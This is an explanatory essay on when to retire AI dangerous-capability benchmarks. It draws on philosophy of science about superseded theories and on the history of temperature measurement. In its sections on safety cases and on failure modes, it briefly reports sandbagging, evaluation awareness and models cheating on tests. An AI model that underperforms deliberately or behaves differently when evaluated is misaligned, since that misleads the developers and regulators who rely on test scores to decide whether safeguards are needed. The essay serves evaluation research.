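# When and how to retire AI safety tests that no longer track capability

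## What safety tests are for and how they stop working

Developers of advanced AI models test each new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, such as whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, break into a computer network or automate AI research. Companies use the results to decide whether a model needs further safeguards before release, and governments have begun to write such tests into law. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis et al., 2025) cites Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act as an example. Many of these tests soon stop being useful, because tasks that the best models fail one year may be easy for the next year's models. Someone then has to decide what to do with the old test and with the safety claims that relied on it.

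A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which people use to compare AI models. Examples include GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model can do something that would enable serious harm, such as a cyberattack. Many dangerous-capability tests are also benchmarks. For example, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists the hacking challenges that Google has used, graded from undergraduate to professional level. Most are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. A program can mark these automatically by checking the string.

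Other dangerous-capability tests need people. In red teaming, experts try to get a model to give dangerous help. In an uplift trial, researchers compare what people achieve with and without AI help, for example when novices attempt laboratory work. These methods test something closer to the real harm, but they are slow and expensive, so developers rely on benchmarks for much of the routine work.

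### From a low score to a release

A rule-out inference is the step from a low test score to the claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. In early 2025, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* described this reasoning in everyday terms: a model that does badly on a biology quiz can hardly help anyone build a bioweapon.

Companies have built this step into their release rules. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels", levels of ability at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. If Google finds that a model has reached none of these levels, it treats the risk as acceptable and may release the model. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) records one such decision. Google ran its full set of tests, concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had reached no critical level,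 and judged the model acceptable for deployment.

As part of that assessment, Google tested the model's AI research ability on five of the seven tasks in RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning problems that take a human engineer several hours each. The model had 16 two-hour attempts at each task. Its combined score stayed well below Google's alert threshold, which the company sets below the critical level. RE-Bench covers only a narrow part of what AI researchers do, so Google reasoned that a model with low scores even there was unlikely to speed up AI progress by much.

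The inference has more steps than the quiz example suggests. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, wrote it out in full for cyberattacks. (A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable.)

- The developer picks a scenario with an attacker, a method and a target, such as a technically minded non-expert who uses the model to find weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. Easy scenarios come first, since a model that fails at those is unlikely to manage harder ones.
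- Because nobody can test the model on real infrastructure, the developer chooses proxy tasks, which stand in for the harm and which a model must be able to do if it is to be of use to the attacker.
- People at different levels of skill attempt the same tasks with only an internet search to help them. Their results fix the threshold, the score at which the model would lift a non-expert to the level of a trained apprentice.
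- The model attempts the tasks, and the developer shows that the score reflects the best it can do.

The last step, which evaluators call elicitation, matters a great deal. It includes better prompts, software tools and extra training on similar tasks. If evaluators put little effort into it, a low score may reflect that lack of effort rather than the model's limits. Goemans and colleagues also considered sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, though in 2024 they still treated it as hypothetical.

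Even a low score from a careful test holds only for a time. *Safety Cases* (2024) says that an argument that a model is safe because it is incapable requires, among other conditions, that the model stay incapable as it learns, or as its developer modifies it, after release. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* adds that tests before release cannot set an upper limit on the ability of a model that improves at a task through repeated attempts. Users also find better prompts and tools once a model is out. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, therefore suggests in *Frontier Capability Assessments* that companies leave a margin for such improvements or treat a result as valid for a limited period.

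### Two meanings of "tracking capability"

People who say that a test tracks capability may mean that it ranks models correctly or that it shows whether a model is below a danger threshold. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a given use or interpretation of a test score, so a test may be valid for one of these uses and worthless for the other.

A benchmark can rank models only while their scores fall somewhere between 0% and 100%. As *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains, a weak model and a far weaker one both score 0%, and a strong model and a far stronger one both score 100%.

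A threshold decision depends on whether a model's score is above or below a line. That line needs a defensible connection to the harm, for instance through the scores of human experts on the same tasks. The test does not need to separate two models that are both far below the line.

Developers make both kinds of claim, sometimes in the same report. In its July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic gives a ranking when it states that the model is not more capable overall than its earlier Claude Fable 5. It gives a threshold decision when it states that Opus 5 does not cross the company's threshold for automated AI research.

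A ranking can sometimes settle a threshold decision. If a new model is weaker in every respect than one already judged safe without safeguards, the developer has good reason to call it safe too. The Frontier Model Forum describes this as a common method, and it suits models that lag behind the best. It cannot show that a model is safe if that model outperforms every earlier one. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that most company frameworks measure new models against existing AI systems, which can gradually make an intolerable risk look normal. For example, if ten successive releases each score five points higher than the last, the total increase is fifty points, even though no single comparison looked alarming.

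### An invented test with 50 tasks

Suppose a developer builds a hacking test with 50 tasks. Security experts agree that any model able to give serious help with a real attack would score at least 20%. The model gets ten attempts at each task, and its score is the share of the 500 attempts that succeed.

A first model scores 6%, or 30 successes. If the developer has tried thoroughly to get the model's best performance, this score supports a rule-out inference. A model with the dangerous ability would have reached 20%, so this one probably lacks it. Chance is unlikely to account for the score falling below 20%. If all 30 successes fall on the same three tasks, and the 50 tasks are a fair sample of their kind, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 17%, still below 20%.

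But the result depends on the scoring rule. If the same 30 successes were spread over 30 different tasks, an attacker who can retry would get through 60% of the tasks. To account for retries, Google's hacking tests make between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and count it as solved if any attempt succeeds. In the invented test, the experts would have to set their 20% line for whichever rule the developer uses.

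A later model scores 85%. The test can no longer rule out danger, because the model has done what the experts said a dangerous model would do. But the score does not prove that the model is dangerous, since the experts did not claim that every model that passes is. The tasks may be much easier than a real attack, which requires the attacker to chain many steps together and stay hidden from defenders. Google makes the same reservation about its multiple-choice questions on biology and chemistry, which cover knowledge that is "necessary, but not sufficient" for causing harm.

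A score below the 20% line is stronger evidence than a score above it, as some invented probabilities show. Suppose the developer initially thinks a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and that 95% of dangerous models and 30% of harmless ones reach the line. A score below the line cuts the developer's estimate to under 1%, while a score above it raises the estimate to only 26%. If harmless models then improve at routine hacking puzzles until 95% of them also reach the line, a score above it leaves the estimate at 10%.

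In September 2026, Anthropic reported that a version of its Mythos 5.1 model without the usual refusals had scored in the range the company associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. The test covered automated influence campaigns, and Anthropic noted that it relied on simulation and appeared to be saturated.

The invented test can also do one of its two jobs while failing at the other. If three strong models score 40%, 60% and 85%, the test still ranks them well but can't rule out danger for any of them. It can't rank three weak models that all score 0% after a proper effort, but those scores support ruling out danger for each one. A developer who discards the test because it no longer separates models may therefore lose a working safety check. The opposite mistake is to keep citing the test as a safety check because it still ranks models.

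### Five ways a test stops working

A test can fail for several reasons, and they call for different repairs.

1. Scores reach the ceiling. The best models get nearly everything right and nobody can tell them apart any more, a state called saturation; a school arithmetic test would do the same for two professional mathematicians.
2. Questions leak. Test questions or answers get into a model's training data, which is called contamination, and the model can then recall an answer it could not have worked out, like a student who has seen the exam paper.
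3. Items are faulty. An ambiguous question, a wrong answer key or a broken scoring program makes the score unreliable, as when a marker follows a key that lists the wrong virus and fails everyone who names the right one.
4. The tasks no longer stand for the harm. The link between test and danger rested on an assumption that has lapsed: a written quiz on laboratory methods may have been a fair stand-in while models handled only text, but it misses a model that can watch a user's experiment through a camera and correct mistakes.
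5. The model behaves differently under test. It recognises the test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and acts otherwise than it would in ordinary use, as a driver slows down for a speed camera.

Every item on the list has some basis in practice. San Joaquin and colleagues cite an analysis that found errors in 57% of the virology questions it examined in MMLU, a widely used general-knowledge benchmark. On the fifth item, Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the testing organisation METR, told the news site Axios that models increasingly cheat and learn to tell when someone is evaluating them (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026).

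When a test is used to rule out a dangerous capability, the direction of an error matters more than its size. The worst error is a score that is too low, because it can clear a dangerous model. Sandbagging lowers scores, and so does a faulty answer key that marks correct answers wrong. Tasks that miss a new route to harm are as bad, because the score may be accurate and still give false reassurance. Saturation is less dangerous, because a developer who sees a score of 98% can tell that it doesn't show the model is harmless and that other evidence is needed.

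Leaks usually push scores up, so they tend to cause false alarms when a developer compares a score with a fixed threshold. When the developer ranks models against each other, leaks can instead hide a danger. If leaked answers inflated the score of an older model that the developer judged safe, a new and more capable model may score lower and pass because of the comparison. Some leaks do not spoil a test. When Anthropic checked the results of Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web-search questions, it found 11 cases in which the system had reached the answer by an unintended route. It blocked the leaks and reran those problems. Eight of the 11 answers were still correct, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

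A model may also score high on a sound test because it has acquired the dangerous ability. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a personal essay by a METR researcher, stresses that if models keep improving, a correct measurement will eventually stop being reassuring. The researcher expects that by mid-2027, at the current pace, no benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous abilities in the most advanced models. A developer who blames the test too quickly could dismiss a true warning. Replacing a test after a high score calls for more care than replacing one after a leak, because the developer has an interest in finding a harder test on which the model scores low.

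Retirement here means withdrawing a test from a use. It is full if it applies to all models, and partial if it applies only to some models, tasks or claims. San Joaquin and colleagues, who use the term "deprecation", similarly distinguish abandoning a benchmark from repairing the parts that still work. In the invented example, the developer could withdraw the 50-task test altogether, keep it for small models, where a low score still rules something out, but stop using it to clear large ones, or build a successor test that serves the same purpose with harder and more realistic attacks. A score of 0% on the successor is reassuring only if its tasks are no harder than causing the harm itself. If they are harder, a dangerous model could fail them all and be cleared.

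## How philosophy of science treats superseded theories

Engineers still calculate with Newton's mechanics, although physicists have had a more accurate theory of motion, Einstein's special relativity, since 1905. This is safe because engineers know where Newton's equations go wrong and by how much. A developer who keeps an old AI test for weak models and stops using it for strong ones is attempting something similar. Philosophers of science who have studied such cases closely disagree about how a new theory should relate to the one it supersedes, and about how often the transition is as tidy as the one from Newton to Einstein.

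### Two senses of "reduction"

Philosophers discuss how an older theory relates to its successor under the name "reduction". Thomas Nickles pointed out in 1973 that the word has two senses, which run in opposite directions. *Theory Reduction in Physics* (Rosaler, 2013) illustrates both with Newtonian mechanics and special relativity. Philosophers say that Newtonian mechanics reduces to special relativity, meaning that the laws of the older theory follow logically from the newer one. Physicists say that special relativity reduces to Newtonian mechanics, meaning that the newer equations turn into the older ones when some quantity becomes very small or very large. An older theory that physicists can recover in this way is a limiting case of the newer one.

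The philosophers' sense of reduction goes back to Ernest Nagel's *The Structure of Science* (1961). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics*, Nagel set two conditions for reducing an older theory to a newer one. Each term found only in the older theory must connect to something in the newer one, and every law of the older theory must follow from the newer theory together with these connections.

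Nagel's main example was the gas law pV = nRT, which links the pressure p, volume V and temperature T of an amount n of gas (R is a constant). A physicist who treats the gas as N tiny hard balls can derive pV = ⅔NE from Newton's laws, where E is the average energy of motion of a ball. Newton's mechanics has no term for temperature, so the physicist adds a "bridge law", E = (3/2)kT, where k is another constant. Substituting this for E gives pV = NkT, which is the gas law in different symbols.

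Strict derivations of this kind hardly ever work. Lawrence Sklar showed this in 1967 with a case that Nagel had thought simple, Galileo's law that falling bodies accelerate at a constant rate. In Newton's theory, gravity weakens with distance from the centre of the Earth, so a body accelerates slightly more as it falls. Over a drop of 100 metres the difference is about 0.003%, far too little for Galileo to notice. But the two laws still contradict each other, so nobody can strictly derive Galileo's law from Newton's theory.

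In Kenneth Schaffner's repaired version of the model, from 1976, scientists derive a corrected form of the old theory from the new one. The corrected form must closely resemble the original and predict more accurately, and the new theory must explain why the original works as well as it does in its domain. Galileo's law meets these conditions. In its corrected form, acceleration depends on height, but height hardly changes over a short drop, so treating acceleration as constant worked. The same formula shows that the law fails far from the Earth, since gravity at the distance of the Moon is only about 1/3,600 as strong as at the Earth's surface.

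Schaffner wrote in 2006 that reductions in the physical sciences are rare and depend on special requirements, as quoted in Drago (2020), *From the two notions of paradigm and reduction between theories*. Rosaler calls "strong analogy", Schaffner's term for the resemblance, vague because it doesn't specify which quantities have to agree or how closely.

### Newton's momentum formula

One case in which physicists can say exactly how closely the old and new theories agree is momentum. In Newton's mechanics a body's momentum equals its mass times its speed, p = mv. In special relativity it is

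p = mv / √(1 − (v/c)²)

where c is the speed of light and m is the mass of the body at rest. The factor 1/√(1 − (v/c)²), which physicists call the Lorentz factor, is almost exactly 1 at low speeds and grows without limit as v approaches c. Newton's figure is therefore too low for every moving body. As a share of the correct momentum, it falls short by 1 − √(1 − (v/c)²). That comes to 0.5% at a tenth of the speed of light, 13% at half the speed of light and 56% at nine-tenths.

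The Lorentz factor also equals an endless sum, which begins

1 + ½(v/c)² + ⅜(v/c)⁴ + …

The leading 1 in the series gives Newton's formula, and the later terms correct it. (The Stanford Encyclopedia entry prints a series with minus signs, which is the expansion of the square root, not of its reciprocal.) A physicist who keeps one or two of the correction terms has a corrected Newtonian theory of the kind Schaffner described. The table shows how far each version falls short of the relativistic momentum.

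| Speed | Newton's formula | With one correction | With two corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 0.5% | 0.004% | under 0.0001% |
| 0.5c | 13% | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| 0.9c | 56% | 39% | 28% |

A theory's validity limits are the stated range within which people can rely on it to a stated accuracy. Newton's formula is accurate to within 1% up to about 0.14c, or 42,000 kilometres per second, but to within 0.1% only up to about 0.045c. At about 30 kilometres per second, the speed at which the Earth moves round the Sun, the error is five parts in a billion. The formula's limits therefore depend on how much error a given purpose allows, and "valid at low speeds" is not specific enough for anyone to use it safely.

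Textbooks often link Newtonian mechanics to special relativity by letting the speed of light grow to infinity, so that the Lorentz factor approaches 1. Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, found this suspicious because the speed of light is a constant in special relativity. He noted that letting the body's speed approach zero instead avoids the problem. The Newtonian and relativistic momenta then both approach zero, so the informative result is that their ratio approaches 1. This limit shows only that the error becomes as small as anyone likes at some low enough speed. To find the error at a given speed, a physicist needs the full formula or its correction terms.

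### Regular and singular limits

The momentum formula changes smoothly as the speed falls, and mathematicians call such a limit regular. In a singular limit, the simplified problem differs in kind from the problems that lead up to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry explains the difference with two quadratic equations, in which ε is a small number that shrinks towards zero.

The first equation is x² + x − 9ε = 0. When ε is 0.01, its solutions are about 0.083 and −1.083. When ε is 0.001, they are about 0.009 and −1.009. Setting ε to zero leaves x² + x = 0, whose solutions are 0 and −1. The solutions of the full equation move smoothly towards these values as ε shrinks to zero, so the limit is regular.

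The second equation is εx² + x − 9 = 0. When ε is 0.01, the solutions are about 8.3 and −108. When ε is 0.001, they are about 8.9 and −1,009. Setting ε to zero removes the squared term and leaves x − 9 = 0, which has the single solution 9. As ε shrinks towards zero, one solution of the full equation approaches 9 and the other goes to minus infinity. The simplified equation therefore gives a good approximation to the first solution when ε is small, but no indication that the second exists.

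Several famous pairs of theories are related by singular limits. In *Theories between theories*, Batterman (1995) argued that the step from relativity to Newton is regular, but that the step from wave optics to ray optics is singular as the wavelength shrinks to zero, and so is the step from quantum to classical mechanics as Planck's constant goes to zero. At the edge of a rainbow, for example, ray optics predicts an infinitely bright line, while wave optics predicts a band of finite brightness with faint extra arcs beside it. Batterman concluded that physicists need a third theory for cases that fall between the two theories in each singular pair. They use catastrophe optics between wave and ray optics, and semiclassical mechanics between quantum and classical mechanics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, singular limits are far more common than regular ones. If so, the momentum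 example is unusually favorable.

An older theory can remain useful despite a singular limit. Opticians still design lenses by tracing rays, and builders still rely on nineteenth-century equations for elastic solids that make no reference to atoms. Builders measure a few properties of the material, such as the stiffness of steel, and use the equations to design bridges that stand up. While scientists argued for two centuries over whether such equations could be derived from the behaviour of atoms, builders could trust them because measurement and experience had shown where they worked.

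### Whether validity limits protect an old theory

In *Established Theories* (1983), the physicist Fritz Rohrlich and the philosopher Larry Hardin built a general account from cases like Newton's. They defined an established theory as a mature theory with known validity limits, and argued that these limits protect it from being falsified by its successor. On this view, Einstein showed the range over which Newton's equations hold, but did not prove Newton wrong about planets or cannonballs. Rohrlich and Hardin could also quantify the claim that an old theory is approximately true by giving the size of its error within its limits.

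Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, had attacked an argument of this kind two decades earlier in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He objected that it would rescue any theory that had ever worked. His example was phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning bodies give off. They used it to explain why some things burn, why metals resemble each other more than their ores do, and why air shrinks when something burns in a closed vessel. If they had claimed nothing else for the theory, nobody could ever have refuted it. Kuhn also argued that scientists who trust a theory only where someone has already tested it can never find the surprises that lead to better theories.

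Kuhn's objection is strong against limits drawn around a list of past successes. It is weaker in the momentum case, because those limits come from a formula that gives the error at any speed, including speeds nobody has tested. But physicists got that formula from relativity. Before 1905 they had no reason to put a limit at 0.14c or anywhere else, and Kuhn stressed that scientists can recast an old theory as a special case only with hindsight, guided by the new one. So people who use a theory before it has a successor are the least able to state its limits, even though they most need to know them.

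### How much a successor keeps

In 1971, the philosopher of physics Heinz Post proposed what he called the general correspondence principle, which says that a new theory should account for whatever was successful in the old one. Laudan quotes him as claiming that, historically, new theories had always explained everything well-confirmed in their predecessors. The principle is more modest than Nagel's demand that every old law be derived from the new theory, because a new theory need not reproduce the old one's mistakes or untested claims.

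Laudan denied that the history of science looks like this. He was arguing against "convergent realists", philosophers who hold that successive theories in a mature science come closer and closer to the truth and that each contains the last as a limiting case. He set out what a limiting case requires:

- Every quantity that has a value in the old theory must also have one in the new theory.
- Under suitable conditions, which the new theory itself allows, the two values must be the same or very close.

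Laudan thought that even the step from nineteenth-century physics to relativity fails the first condition. Physicists of that period believed that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, and their theories included claims about its density and fine structure. Relativity has no aether, so it gives no value for the aether's density, even at low speeds. The old physics as a whole is therefore not a limiting case of relativity, though some of its equations are.

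Laudan listed other changes in which scientists dropped an old theory's central mechanisms. Copernicus abandoned the equant, a geometric device in Ptolemy's astronomy. Modern genetics does not contain Charles Darwin's theory of pangenesis as a special case. Scientists seem not to have minded such losses. Laudan knew of nobody who had criticised the wave theory of light for failing to keep the mechanisms of the earlier particle theory, and he warned that a strict rule of retention would have ruled out relativity and statistical mechanics.

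Most of these cases are evidence against the claim that whole theories survive, but not against Post's narrower principle, since nobody had confirmed the density of the aether. Laudan also said that scientists sometimes lose confirmed predictions and observable laws, but he mainly cited his earlier work for this.

When a field replaces a theory, it can lose something the old theory did well and stop noticing the loss. Kuhn described such a loss in chemistry. Chemists could use the phlogiston theory to explain why metals are so alike, but they lost that explanation when Antoine Lavoisier did away with phlogiston in the late eighteenth century. They then changed their standards, and for much of the nineteenth century they did not fault a theory for failing to explain the qualities of compounds. They recovered explanations of this kind only in the twentieth century, with the help of quantum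 mechanics.

Kuhn's second objection applies even where the equations match. "Mass" appears in both Newton's and Einstein's laws, but Newtonian mass is always conserved, while Einsteinian mass can turn into energy. A physicist who restricts relativity to low speeds gets equations that look like Newton's but still refer to Einsteinian mass. Kuhn therefore called the derivation spurious, though he accepted that it explains why Newton's laws had seemed to work and entitles a driver to act as if the world were Newtonian. That is mostly enough for someone who wants only reliable predictions, but it is less satisfying for someone who wants to know whether the old and new theories describe the same thing.

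### The realists' replies

Realists have answered mainly by conceding that whole theories don't survive and asking which parts do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* traces this strategy to the French scientists Henri Poincaré and Pierre Duhem, who wrote around 1900. Poincaré's favourite case was Augustin Fresnel's equations for how much light a surface such as glass reflects. Fresnel thought light was a vibration in the aether. James Clerk Maxwell's later theory describes it as an electromagnetic wave, but the same equations hold. Poincaré concluded that the relations between quantities survive when scientists change their account of what underlies them. Duhem similarly argued that the part of a theory that classifies and connects experimental laws tends to last, while the part that explains them tends not to.

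Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam's work on reference also offers an answer to Kuhn's point about changed meanings. They argued that a scientific term can refer to whatever causes certain observed effects, however people describe that cause. On their account, physicists with very different theories of electricity were all talking about the same thing. Critics reply that terms would then refer too easily, since the effects are bound to have some cause.

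William Newton-Smith argued in 1981 that theories can all be false and still get nearer the truth. His evidence was that newer theories predict better than older ones, which would be mysterious if they did not capture more of the truth. In the 1990s, Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos examined old theories in more detail, separating the assumptions that had produced successful predictions from those that had not contributed to them. They argued that scientists had kept the assumptions that produced the successes.

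The philosopher Kyle Stanford objected that this result is guaranteed in advance, because realists use today's theory to decide both which parts of the old theory were true and which parts produced its successes. Psillos answered that one can first find out which assumptions the old theory's predictions depended on, without asking what happened to them later, and only then check whether they survived. His answer is sound as a method, but it has to be carried out case by case.

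### No rejection without a replacement

Kuhn agreed with Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who otherwise criticised him sharply, that scientists do not give up a theory merely because it fails a test. According to Kuhn, they reject an established theory only when another is available to replace it, and only after comparing both theories with nature and with each other.

In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968), Lakatos distinguishes refuting a theory from rejecting it, using the planet Mercury as an example. The point of Mercury's orbit closest to the Sun shifts slightly more each century than Newton's theory allows. Astronomers knew of the discrepancy for more than fifty years and kept the theory. Mercury may have refuted Newton's theory of gravity, but physicists rejected the theory only when they had Einstein's.

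He gave two reasons for this patience. Every theory faces some observations that don't fit it from the start, so scientists who dropped each theory at its first failure would soon have none left. The fault may also lie in the measurement, including the assumptions behind it. In the early nineteenth century William Prout suggested that all atoms are built from hydrogen atoms, which would make every atomic weight a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. Chemists then measured the atomic weight of chlorine as 35.5, which seemed to refute him. Their measurement was accurate, but they had assumed that their purified chlorine consisted of one kind of atom. It is a mixture of two, with weights close to 35 and 37.

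Lakatos (1970), in *Science as Successful Prediction*, counts a theory as falsified only when a rival meets three conditions. The rival must predict something new that was unlikely or impossible on the old theory, explain the old theory's previous success, and have at least some of its new predictions confirmed by observation. The first and third conditions stop scientists from escaping a refutation by merely redescribing the awkward fact.

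Laudan rejected the second condition. He argued that if a new theory is simpler than the old one and has more confirmed consequences, scientists should prefer it even if it cannot explain why the old one worked. Explaining a rival's success also does not make a theory with fewer confirmed consequences better. He granted that scientists can often compare the two theories' predictions and identify where the old one worked and where it failed, but such a comparison does not come close to explaining why it worked.

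Laudan is right that a good explanation of the past cannot make up for poor predictions. But Lakatos's condition has a practical use that Laudan's argument does not address. Scientists who know why the old theory worked can tell in advance where it will stop working, even in cases where they have not compared predictions.

The rule against rejecting a theory without a replacement also has a limited scope. Kuhn and Lakatos were describing how scientists choose the theory that guides their research, and the rule doesn't require anyone to trust that theory's predictions where it is known to fail. An astronomer before Einstein could keep working with Newton's theory without relying on its prediction for Mercury.

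### Three demands on a successor test

If tests are enough like theories, these debates suggest three demands we could make of the developer of a successor test. The hypothetical hacking test, on which experts expected any dangerous model to score at least 20%, can illustrate them.

The developer should first state the limits of the old test. As with Newton's formula, this means giving the range of cases the test covers and its accuracy within that range. For example, the developer could state that, among models without a certain kind of software tool, no more than one dangerous model in twenty would score below 20%. Kuhn's phlogiston argument applies to a developer who claims only that the test worked on the models where it has worked. That claim protects the test from criticism but gives no information about the next model.

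Within those limits, the successor should reproduce the old test's verdicts, which the developer can check by running both tests on the same weaker models. The scores and tasks can differ, since scientists have often changed a theory's whole mechanism and kept its confirmed results. Following Post, the successor needs to reproduce only the verdicts that were well supported, because a test that repeats the old one's mistakes is no improvement. Kyle Stanford's objection suggests that the developer should decide which old verdicts were sound before looking at the new results, or the agreement will prove nothing. Even if the tests agree on weaker models, stronger models may have abilities with no counterpart in weaker ones, just as a quadratic equation can have a second solution with no counterpart in the linear equation.

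Finally, the developer should explain why the old test fails outside its limits. In the example, harmless models might have become good enough at routine hacking puzzles to reach 20% too. Laudan would not require such an explanation, and a new test with a much better record might be worth adopting without one. But a developer who cannot explain why the old test failed has little basis for saying which models it still works for, or whether the new test will fail for the same reason.

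## How measurement theory sets and extends the range of a test

Mercury freezes at about −39 °C, so a mercury thermometer cannot measure temperatures below that. In 1735 the explorer Johann Georg Gmelin recorded about −84 °C in Siberia, colder than any reading weather stations there have confirmed since. The mercury in his thermometer had probably frozen. Mercury shrinks as it solidifies, so the column fell much further than it would have from the cold alone, and nothing about the reading showed that the instrument had failed.

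In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, describes how scientists found the point where mercury thermometers stop working and then measured temperatures beyond it, with no list of true temperatures to check their instruments against. A developer whose test no longer works for the strongest models faces a similar problem.

### Measuring without a known true value

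Chang describes the difficulty as circular. Nobody can observe temperature directly, so scientists infer it from something they can see, such as the height of a column of liquid. To do this, they need a rule that links height to temperature. But to test the rule, they would already need to know the temperatures, which takes a thermometer.

Instrument makers marked each thermometer at the freezing and boiling points of water and divided the distance between the marks into 100 equal parts. Thermometers filled with different liquids agreed at those two points but disagreed between them. When a mercury thermometer read 50, an alcohol one read about 44 and a water one about 26. Each was right if its liquid expanded evenly with temperature, but nobody could check that without a thermometer they already trusted.

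In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers without knowing the true temperature. He built several of the same type with small differences and compared their readings. Above 300 °C, mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass differed by several degrees, while air thermometers filled to different pressures agreed. Two thermometers that disagree can't both be right, so Regnault had grounds to stop using mercury for precise work at those temperatures. The agreement among air thermometers was weaker evidence of accuracy, since they could all have shared the same error.

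Chang calls the longer process "epistemic iteration". Scientists start with a standard they know to be imperfect, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. People trusted the earliest thermometers because the readings mostly matched what they felt with their hands. Later they trusted the thermometer over their hands, for instance when the same lukewarm water felt warm to a cold hand and cool to a hot one. In the nineteenth century William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined temperature using the theory of heat instead of any particular substance, and physicists could then correct the air thermometer too.

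Scientists extended the temperature scale below −39 °C, the freezing point of mercury, by checking different kinds of thermometer against each other. In the early 1780s Thomas Hutchins, working at Hudson Bay to a plan by the chemist Henry Cavendish, stood a mercury thermometer in a larger vessel of mercury and froze the mercury in the vessel. A pure substance stays at one temperature while it freezes, so the thermometer settled near −39 °C while its own mercury was still liquid. Hutchins had found the thermometer's lower limit without a better instrument to compare it with. In 1837 Claude Pouillet measured about −79 °C with an air thermometer and with a thermocouple, a junction of two metals whose voltage depends on temperature. The two instruments work on unrelated principles, and their readings agreed to about a tenth of a degree.

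Chang uses cases like these to draw out two conditions for extending a standard. The old and new instruments should give results that agree wherever both work. If people already have some idea of the quantity in the new range, the new instrument's results should fit that idea.

The potter Josiah Wedgwood failed on the first condition. In the 1780s he measured the heat of kilns by how much small pieces of clay shrank. He used the expansion of a piece of silver to connect his clay scale with the ordinary one. He had measured that expansion only up to the boiling point of water, and he assumed it continued at the same rate up to red heat. He therefore put the melting point of silver at 4,717 °F, or about 2,600 °C, when the modern figure is 962 °C. Wedgwood could still use his clay pieces to rank one kiln above another. The error came from how he linked the two scales, and it grew as he moved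 further from the temperatures where both had been in use.

### One scale, several instruments

The International Temperature Scale of 1990, which national standards laboratories use, assigns different instruments to different ranges.

| Range | Instrument |
|---|---|
| −272.5 °C to −268.15 °C | Vapour pressure of liquid helium |
| −270.15 °C to −248.6 °C | Helium gas thermometer |
| −259.35 °C to 961.78 °C | Platinum resistance thermometer |
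| Above 961.78 °C | Radiation thermometer |

The ranges meet at fixed points, temperatures at which pure substances change state. For example, the freezing point of silver, 961.78 °C, is the top of the platinum thermometer's range and can serve as the reference for the radiation thermometer. At the cold end the ranges overlap, and laboratories calibrate the gas thermometer partly against the helium vapour-pressure thermometer, at a temperature both can measure.

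The 1990 scale also retired the thermocouple, which the previous scale, from 1968, had used between about 631 °C and 1,064 °C. The thermocouple's readings were reproducible only to about 0.2 °C, so the 1990 scale replaced it with the platinum thermometer over most of that range. Industry still uses thermocouples of the same type because 0.2 °C is accurate enough for most furnaces. The new scale also slightly changed temperatures that nobody had questioned. The boiling point of water at standard pressure, for example, changed from exactly 100 °C to about 99.974 °C.

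### Validity as a property of a use

Whether a test is valid depends on its use. A mercury thermometer works for a fever but is useless in a Siberian winter. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued that researchers validate an inference from a score, not the test itself. For a trait that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety, the evidence has to come from a network of expected relations with other measurements. In 1989, Samuel Messick extended the idea to the actions people take on the basis of scores. Under the American Psychological Association's ethics code, whether a test is obsolete similarly depends on its current purpose.

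Michael Kane turned this into a working method in 2013. The test's user lists every inference between the score and the decision, along with the assumptions each one needs, then looks for evidence for and against them. Kane compared the inferences to the spans of a bridge, which can't be crossed if any span fails, so the user should put the most effort into the weakest inference.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, applied Kane's method to machine learning. They distinguish five inferences, each with its own conditions. For the invented hacking test with 50 tasks, a developer who goes from a score of 6% to a release would make a version of each:

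- Generalisation: the model would do about as badly on new tasks of the same kind. This requires that the tasks did not influence the model's training and that there are enough of them.
- Extrapolation: it would also do badly on other hacking tests.
- Conceptualisation: it could not give serious help with a real attack, because the tasks capture what such help involves.
- Predictability: the low score reflects a real limit. In the safety case, this means that no better prompt or software tool would raise it much.
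- Decision: the developer may release the model without further safeguards, given the costs of being wrong in either direction.

A leaked question undermines the generalisation step, and a new route to harm undermines the conceptualisation step. In either case, the developer has to withdraw every claim that depends on the undermined step, but may keep claims that rely only on earlier steps.

Freiesleben and Zezulka worked through two cases. In the first, researchers had taken falling error rates on ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in photographs, as evidence of progress in image recognition generally. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet from scratch, following the original procedure, and ran the old models on the new version. Like Regnault, they were comparing two instruments of the same design. The models did 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their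 ranking stayed the same. Other image datasets showed a similar pattern. Freiesleben and Zezulka concluded that ImageNet scores support claims about which model is better, but not about how often a model will be wrong elsewhere.

This result is a problem for dangerous-capability tests, because threshold decisions depend on the score itself. If scores on two hacking tests built the same way differ by a tenth or more, a model just below the threshold on one could be above it on the other.

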